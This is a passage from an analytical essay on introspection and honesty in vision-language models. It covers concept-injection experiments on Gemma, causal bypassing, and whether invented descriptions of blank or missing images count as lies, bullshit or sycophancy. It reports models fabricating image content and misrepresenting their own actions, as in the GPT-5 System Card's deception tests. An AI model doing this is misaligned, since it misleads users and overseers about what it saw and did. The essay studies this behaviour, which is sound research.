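Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also injected concepts at the image tokens. Vectors derived from text did not work there, so they built visual vectors from the model's hidden states for pictures of each object. When they added these to a grey picture's tokens at layer 21 of 62, Gemma reported seeing the object in 47–49% of trials, but reported an injection in at most 2%. In one example, it described pizzas when shown a photograph of a zebra. Injections inside the vision encoder led to reports of seeing the object in up to 43% of trials and no reports of an injected thought.

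Random vectors at the image tokens had the opposite effect. They never made Gemma report the target object, but led it to report an injection in up to 46% of trials. The comparison isn't exact, because that figure comes from a strength of 0.8, four times that of the visual vectors. The result still shows that Gemma can report a disturbance at the image's positions. It mostly treats a disturbance that resembles a real object as part of the picture, which fits with models recognising image content by its form.

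To find the layers at which the picture interferes with reports of thoughts, the researchers replaced its tokens with those of a grey picture from a chosen layer onwards. Replacing them from layer 5 or 15 restored the rate of correct reports to about 33%. Replacing them from layer 25 or later did not help, and Gemma then reported the injected concept as visible in 69–77% of trials. By layer 25, the text tokens evidently already carried enough information to indicate that an object was visible, and the injection at layer 37 determined which object Gemma reported.

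The researchers then tested whether they could get Gemma to report the thoughts it had previously failed to report. They compared hidden states at layer 45 in trials where the model leaned towards "yes" and towards "no" on the injection question, and added the difference during its later replies. With the prompt that asks about the injection first, correct reports rose from zero to 38.7%, so information about the concept was still available. With the introduction adapted from Lindsey's, "yes" answers rose to 39% but correct reports only to 2.7%, and Gemma still named the concept as visible in 49% of trials. In that case, Gemma seems to fail because it attributes the concept to the wrong source, not just because it is reluctant to report an injection.

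### From planted concepts to false captions

Injecting a concept can also produce what looks like an ordinary object hallucination. The researchers asked Gemma to caption 108 photographs, without mentioning thoughts or injections, and for each photograph they injected the concept of an object that was not in it. No caption mentioned the object without the injection. When they injected the concept while the model wrote, 5% of captions mentioned the object at α = 0.2 and 42% did at α = 0.4. Adding the object's visual vector to the image tokens at α = 0.2 raised the share to 87%.

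The same kinds of injection had much less effect when the researchers asked whether the object was in the photograph. The share of "yes" answers rose from 7% to between 12% and 19%, and injecting an unrelated object or a random vector had a similar effect. Gemma answered "yes" for 96% of the objects that were present, so the injected vector doesn't reproduce everything a real object contributes. Wang and Lai found a similar gap for natural hallucinations, where models often rejected an object they had just put in a caption.

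### Reports that bypass the state

A model's report of its internal state may be correct without depending on that state. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that an intervention can change the state and the report by separate routes, which they call causal bypassing. For example, injecting a vector for "bread" may lead a model to write that it is thinking about bread only because the vector makes the word more likely.

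They therefore consider naming the concept weak evidence and detecting the injection much better evidence. A vector for bread has no obvious connection to the idea of an injection, so it should not directly produce the claim that one occurred.

A reader of the post disagreed, arguing that a vector that inclines a model to talk about bread might make it say "yes" because that gives it a chance to mention bread. The reader compared this to a playwright who will win $1,000 for working the word "aardvark" naturally into a play. In a scene where a neuroscientist stimulates a patient's brain and asks what the patient feels, the playwright can have the patient say "yes" and describe an aardvark.

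Lindsey tested this by inviting Claude Opus 4.1 to talk about any concept it liked if it detected no injection. The model could then mention bread whether or not it reported an injection, but it still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues used a stricter control for naming in *Latent Introspection* (2026). They removed the injection before asking the question, and the model had to answer with the number of a concept in a freshly shuffled list. A tendency to say "bread" would not help it pick the right number, yet its answers still carried information about the injected concept.

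An injection might also make a model more likely to answer "yes" to questions in general. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) found this effect in small models, using questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Lindsey found no such effect in Claude Opus 4.1, and in Gemma-3-27B the injections changed none of 100 correct "no" answers to "yes".

Ruling out these explanations doesn't establish what the model detects. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they didn't change the hidden states but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. When Gemma-3-27B could choose only between an injection and no intervention, it classed some of these prompts as injections. When it could also choose "textual manipulation", it failed to distinguish the prompts from injections. Singh et al. infer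 that the model may detect that something is out of place without any specific access to its own hidden states. This would mean that when Gemma reports on pictures, "injected" can mean "does not fit here", which would also explain why it doesn't detect object-like content in the image tokens.

The report may also require very little access to the model's own computation. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) asked text models to identify which of nine sentences had disturbed activations. A linear probe could find the sentence 37.2% of the time even in an untrained network, compared with 11.1% by guessing. A strong injection leaves an easily read trace, and a model can learn to read it without access to anything else about its computation.

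### Planted content and natural hallucination

In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) show why a test needs both natural and planted states. They trained text models to report internal values, such as the activation of a particular neuron. After ordinary training, the reports closely matched the natural values. But when the researchers replaced a value during a run, the reports often didn't reflect the change, especially for later layers. The models must therefore have inferred the natural values from something correlated with them. Training on replaced values largely fixed this.

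Tang and colleagues also describe the reverse failure, in which a model reports replaced values correctly but not natural ones. Such a model is detecting an anomaly rather than reading the signal. Experiments with injected concepts can't rule this out, because they contain only planted content. In the models that Tang and colleagues trained, natural and replaced values passed through overlapping but different sets of attention heads.

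Gemma's 34.7% therefore doesn't estimate how often a VLM could recognise its own hallucinations. When a model hallucinates a refrigerator in a kitchen, the concept fits the scene and comes from the model's normal processing. The injected concepts were unrelated to the picture, and the prompt stated that they might appear. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues say that their results show one way hallucinations could arise, and leave open whether natural hallucinations arise this way.

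One of their smaller experiments comes closer to the human case because the model produced the imagined content itself. They asked Gemma to write "This is a photo of a" followed by the name of the visible object, while imagining a different object. Its hidden states moved towards the imagined object, and for 95–99% of concepts in the later layers they moved further than when Gemma was told not to think about it. The researchers did not then ask Gemma whether it had seen or imagined the object. Asking that after the instruction was removed from the conversation would test reality monitoring without an injection.

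Concept injection also adds something to the hidden states, whereas not seeing an object is a lack of visual evidence. A closer test would start with a photograph of a kitchen with a refrigerator, remove the refrigerator direction from the image tokens, and ask the model what it sees. If the model still named a refrigerator because the room is a kitchen, the researcher could ask whether it had seen the refrigerator or assumed it, and would know the right answer.

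## Whether describing an unseen image is dishonest

Someone who describes a photograph they know is blank is lying, but someone who misreads a blurred photograph could give the same description by mistake. The difference is the speaker's state of mind, so whether a VLM's invented description is dishonest depends on whether the model has internal states that play a similar role.

### Error, lying, bullshit and self-deception

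Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a street, but the file arrives as a black rectangle. The user asks what is happening in the picture, and the model describes parked cars, a cyclist and a bakery.

An error requires only that the speaker is wrong about something. A speaker who wrongly believes that the picture shows a street, and says so, is mistaken but sincere. The model would also be mistaken but sincere if its hidden states represented the picture as showing a street.

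A lie is a claim the speaker believes is false, and most definitions also require an intent to mislead the listener. For "this picture shows a street" to be a lie, the model would need a state that represents the claim as false and, on those definitions, something like an aim to mislead.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. The speaker doesn't have to believe that it is true or that it is false. A student who fills an essay with plausible dates because they sound right is bullshitting, whether or not the student knows the real ones. The model would fit this definition if it described a street because the question made one likely, regardless of whether the picture showed one.

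Self-deception has the most requirements. People deceive themselves when they have evidence against a claim but come to believe it because of some motive. To do the same, the model would need a record of the black rectangle, a false representation of a street, and something like a motive that stops it from using the record to correct the representation.

A reply can also mislead without stating anything false. If a user asks whether a black picture contains skis, the answer "no" is true, but it implies that there was an ordinary picture to check. A user who knew that the upload had failed would send the file again.

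### From a difference to a belief

The argument for calling the street description dishonest is that the model contained information that the picture was black, and the reply gave the user no hint of it. Probes separate black pictures from photographs almost perfectly, even in models that nearly always invent an answer, and the black picture often makes an admission more probable. Hong and Quan call this pattern "split beliefs" and argue that a failure to notice the black picture can't explain the invented answer.

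The weak step is inferring a belief from a difference in hidden states. A compressed image file of a black rectangle is much smaller than one of a street, but the small file does not believe that its picture is black. The hidden states may likewise differ without the model believing anything about the picture. In eight of the nine models, the probe was already at least 99.6% accurate after the language model's first layer, when the model had had little opportunity to draw any conclusion from the picture. Hong and Quan accept part of this objection by acknowledging that the probe doesn't test whether the model uses the signal to decide on its answer.

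### Four standards for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose how to tell when an internal difference amounts to a belief. They look for a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false and that the model uses when working out what to write. They leave open whether language models have one, but they reject the argument that a system trained to predict text can't have beliefs, because evolution selected people for reproduction rather than for knowing the truth, and people still form true beliefs in many areas.

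Their four standards are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and a state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. In the street case, the candidate belief is a state that tags "this picture shows a street" as false.

Accuracy requires that the decoded beliefs be mostly true on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein compare choosing these questions to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one would start with whether there are chairs in the room rather than with monetary policy. The probes correctly detect whether a picture is completely black, which is about as basic as a visual question can be.

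However, a probe can be accurate because it tracks some other property that coincides with truth in the test data. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", to another team's data, the accuracy of that team's probes on common facts fell from over 80% to 40–60%. With black rectangles, "the picture is dark" and "no objects are visible" are always both true, and "the question can't be answered" usually is too. Other examples could separate these properties. A photograph of a street at night is dark but shows objects, and the model can answer "What colour is this picture?" from a black rectangle alone.

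Coherence requires the model's beliefs to be consistent with one another, including across rewordings and logical combinations of sentences. A picture that is completely black can't also show a street, so a coherent model's degrees of belief would satisfy

P(completely black) + P(shows a street) ≤ 1

If the model gave the first claim a probability of 95%, it could give the second at most 5%. In the nearest available evidence, the black rectangle made Qwen3-VL-8B much more likely to call the picture black, but usually barely more likely to say it couldn't answer. Hong and Quan's scores measure how likely the model is to write a sentence, not whether it represents the sentence as true, so this pattern isn't necessarily incoherent. Some questions can also be answered from a black picture, such as whether any skis are visible.

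A more direct test would be to train a probe on true and false statements about ordinary photographs, then apply it to statements about the black picture. If the probe classed both "the picture is completely black" and "there is a cyclist in the picture" as true, the model would have no consistent view of the picture that its reply could contradict.

Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. Here, the same probe should detect the lack of visual evidence in a black rectangle, random noise and a photograph without the object in question. The probes that Pramono and colleagues moved between hidden outcomes and shortened videos only partly met this standard.

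But a lack of uniformity would do little to show that the model isn't being dishonest. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement that makes a representation useful to researchers, and they allow that a model could track the truth piecemeal. A person can lie about a black picture even if their brain handles a noisy one very differently. The lack of uniformity would mainly make it harder to build a lie detector that works on new cases.

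Use requires the model to rely on the state as a person relies on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If a researcher pushes the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the state. The equivalent test here would be to take a model that correctly describes the picture as black, push its state towards "this picture shows a street", and see whether it starts to describe a street.

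When a model describes a street it was not shown, it is harder to tell whether it uses an internal state representing that the image is missing. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs would help a model deceive as well as tell the truth, so the model could be concealing its belief, or the state could have no influence on the reply. A model concealing its belief might keep to vague claims that are hard to check. Asadi and colleagues found no such caution when images were missing, since many of the invented descriptions were very specific. The null results from patching don't show that the state is unused, because those experiments could easily have missed its influence.

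The state that separates black pictures from photographs thus clearly meets only the standard of accuracy, and only on an easy test. This isn't enough to call the street description a lie. Bullshit requires less, and seems to best describe the replies that Hong and Quan class as language shortcuts, where the model's predictions are much the same with the photograph and the black rectangle. The term fits visual sycophancy less clearly, because there the picture changes the predictions considerably. If the model's hidden states falsely represented a street, the reply would be an error, or possibly self-deception, but nobody has yet found such a representation in a model.

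### Sycophancy or akrasia

Hong and Quan use "visual sycophancy" to mean only that the model has registered a blank image but still gives the kind of answer a user would expect. They do not mean that it seeks approval, and their experiments put no pressure on it to please anyone. They consider "visual akrasia" an equally good name. Akrasia is Greek for weakness of will, which they explain as acting against one's own better evidence.

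Sycophancy usually implies more than this. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) treats it as a separate problem from invented answers about missing images. OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy in conversations like those of real users, and used the scores as a reward signal in training. If the street description were sycophantic in the usual sense, it should become more likely when the user seems eager for a description, and less likely when the user says they would be glad to hear about a failed upload. Hong and Quan didn't vary what the user appeared to want, so we can't tell from their results whether this happens.

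Akrasia in its traditional sense requires a judgement, though not a wish to please. A smoker is akratic if they light a cigarette despite judging that they shouldn't, but not if they merely own a leaflet on the harms of smoking that they have never read. The probes may have found something closer to that unread evidence than to a judgement.

He and Chen's results come closer to akrasia. Their models rarely declined to answer unanswerable questions, but recognised most of these questions as unanswerable when asked whether they could be answered. However, the models made that judgement in a separate run, so a model that went straight to an answer may never have made it.

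### Sincere but wrong about itself

If the user asks whether the model really looked at the picture and it replies that it did, the claim is about the model, not about what the picture shows. To lie about this, the model would have to represent how it produced the description. A model that doesn't represent this could sincerely give a false answer.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, call a model's self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process connects the two. They drop the traditional requirements that introspection be direct and that it give access nobody else has. They apply the definition to two of Google's Gemini models.

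Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a short poem about elephants and described its creative process. It claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that the account most likely imitates how people describe their writing, and they don't count it as introspection.

Comșa and Shanahan reach a different conclusion about temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. The model can't read this setting directly, but the setting affects the text the model writes and then processes as context. At a low temperature, Gemini 1.0 Pro described its recent responses as consistent and correctly estimated that its temperature was low. They count this inference as a minimal form of introspection because the setting helped to cause the report. That causal link requires the estimate to change with the setting, but when given the same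 prompt at a high temperature, the model replied that it didn't directly have such a parameter.

The claim "I looked at the picture and saw a street" may be like the account of the poem. People who describe a photograph have usually looked at it, so a model trained on their writing could make the same claim whether or not it had seen a picture. If it had not, the claim would be false without being a lie.

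A model could also reread its description, find only things that almost any street would have, and infer that it had been guessing, much as it might estimate its temperature from its own output. This could count as introspection under Comșa and Shanahan's definition, even though the user could draw the same conclusion from the same text. But the method would fail if the description were full of invented detail, such as the number plates and crowd counts in Asadi and colleagues' study. A report that depended on the internal state separating black pictures from photographs would not fail in this way.

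### What developers ask for

Developers can require honest behaviour without determining what a model believes. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) reorganises it around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

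The street description misstates what the model did, because it presents the cars and the cyclist as things found in the picture, and the model can't have found them there. It is harder to say whether the description also misstates what the model knows, because this again depends on what counts as a belief.

Faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI treats as the foundational value, also favours admitting that an image is missing. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, the model should grasp what people want and not just follow their instructions word for word. Someone who asks for only a number from a chart presumably wants the number that is in the chart. If the chart is missing, a model that follows this principle should report that, even though doing so breaks the requested format. GPT-5.2 often did the opposite in OpenAI's tests.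 OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the spec's five values as principles and rules of action, and contrasts them with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. When a model receives a black image, a rule of action is easier to enforce because a developer can compare the reply with the file. Whether the model has an honest character depends more on the states that produced the reply, which are much harder to establish.

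OpenAI has described answers about missing images in terms of both deception and hallucination. The *GPT-5 System Card* has separate sections on deception and hallucination, and its test with the charts removed is in the deception section. That section also covers coding tasks that can't be completed and browsing tasks with broken tools, where a model may claim to have done work that it hasn't. But OpenAI also writes there that earlier models "would hallucinate answers" when an image was unavailable.

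The card defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. This definition requires neither a belief nor an intention to mislead. If the model's reasoning includes a statement that no chart arrived, but its answer gives a figure as if from the chart, the answer misrepresents the reasoning. Pramono and colleagues found a milder version of this in their video tests, where some models' reasoning included doubts that their answers left out. If both the reasoning and the answer describe an imaginary chart, they match, and the only misrepresentation is the implied claim to have read a chart. OpenAI reports a single deception rate for the chart test, which doesn't distinguish between these cases.

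Anthropic classifies a similar failure as an "input hallucination", so its hallucination rate and another company's deception rate may measure much the same behaviour.
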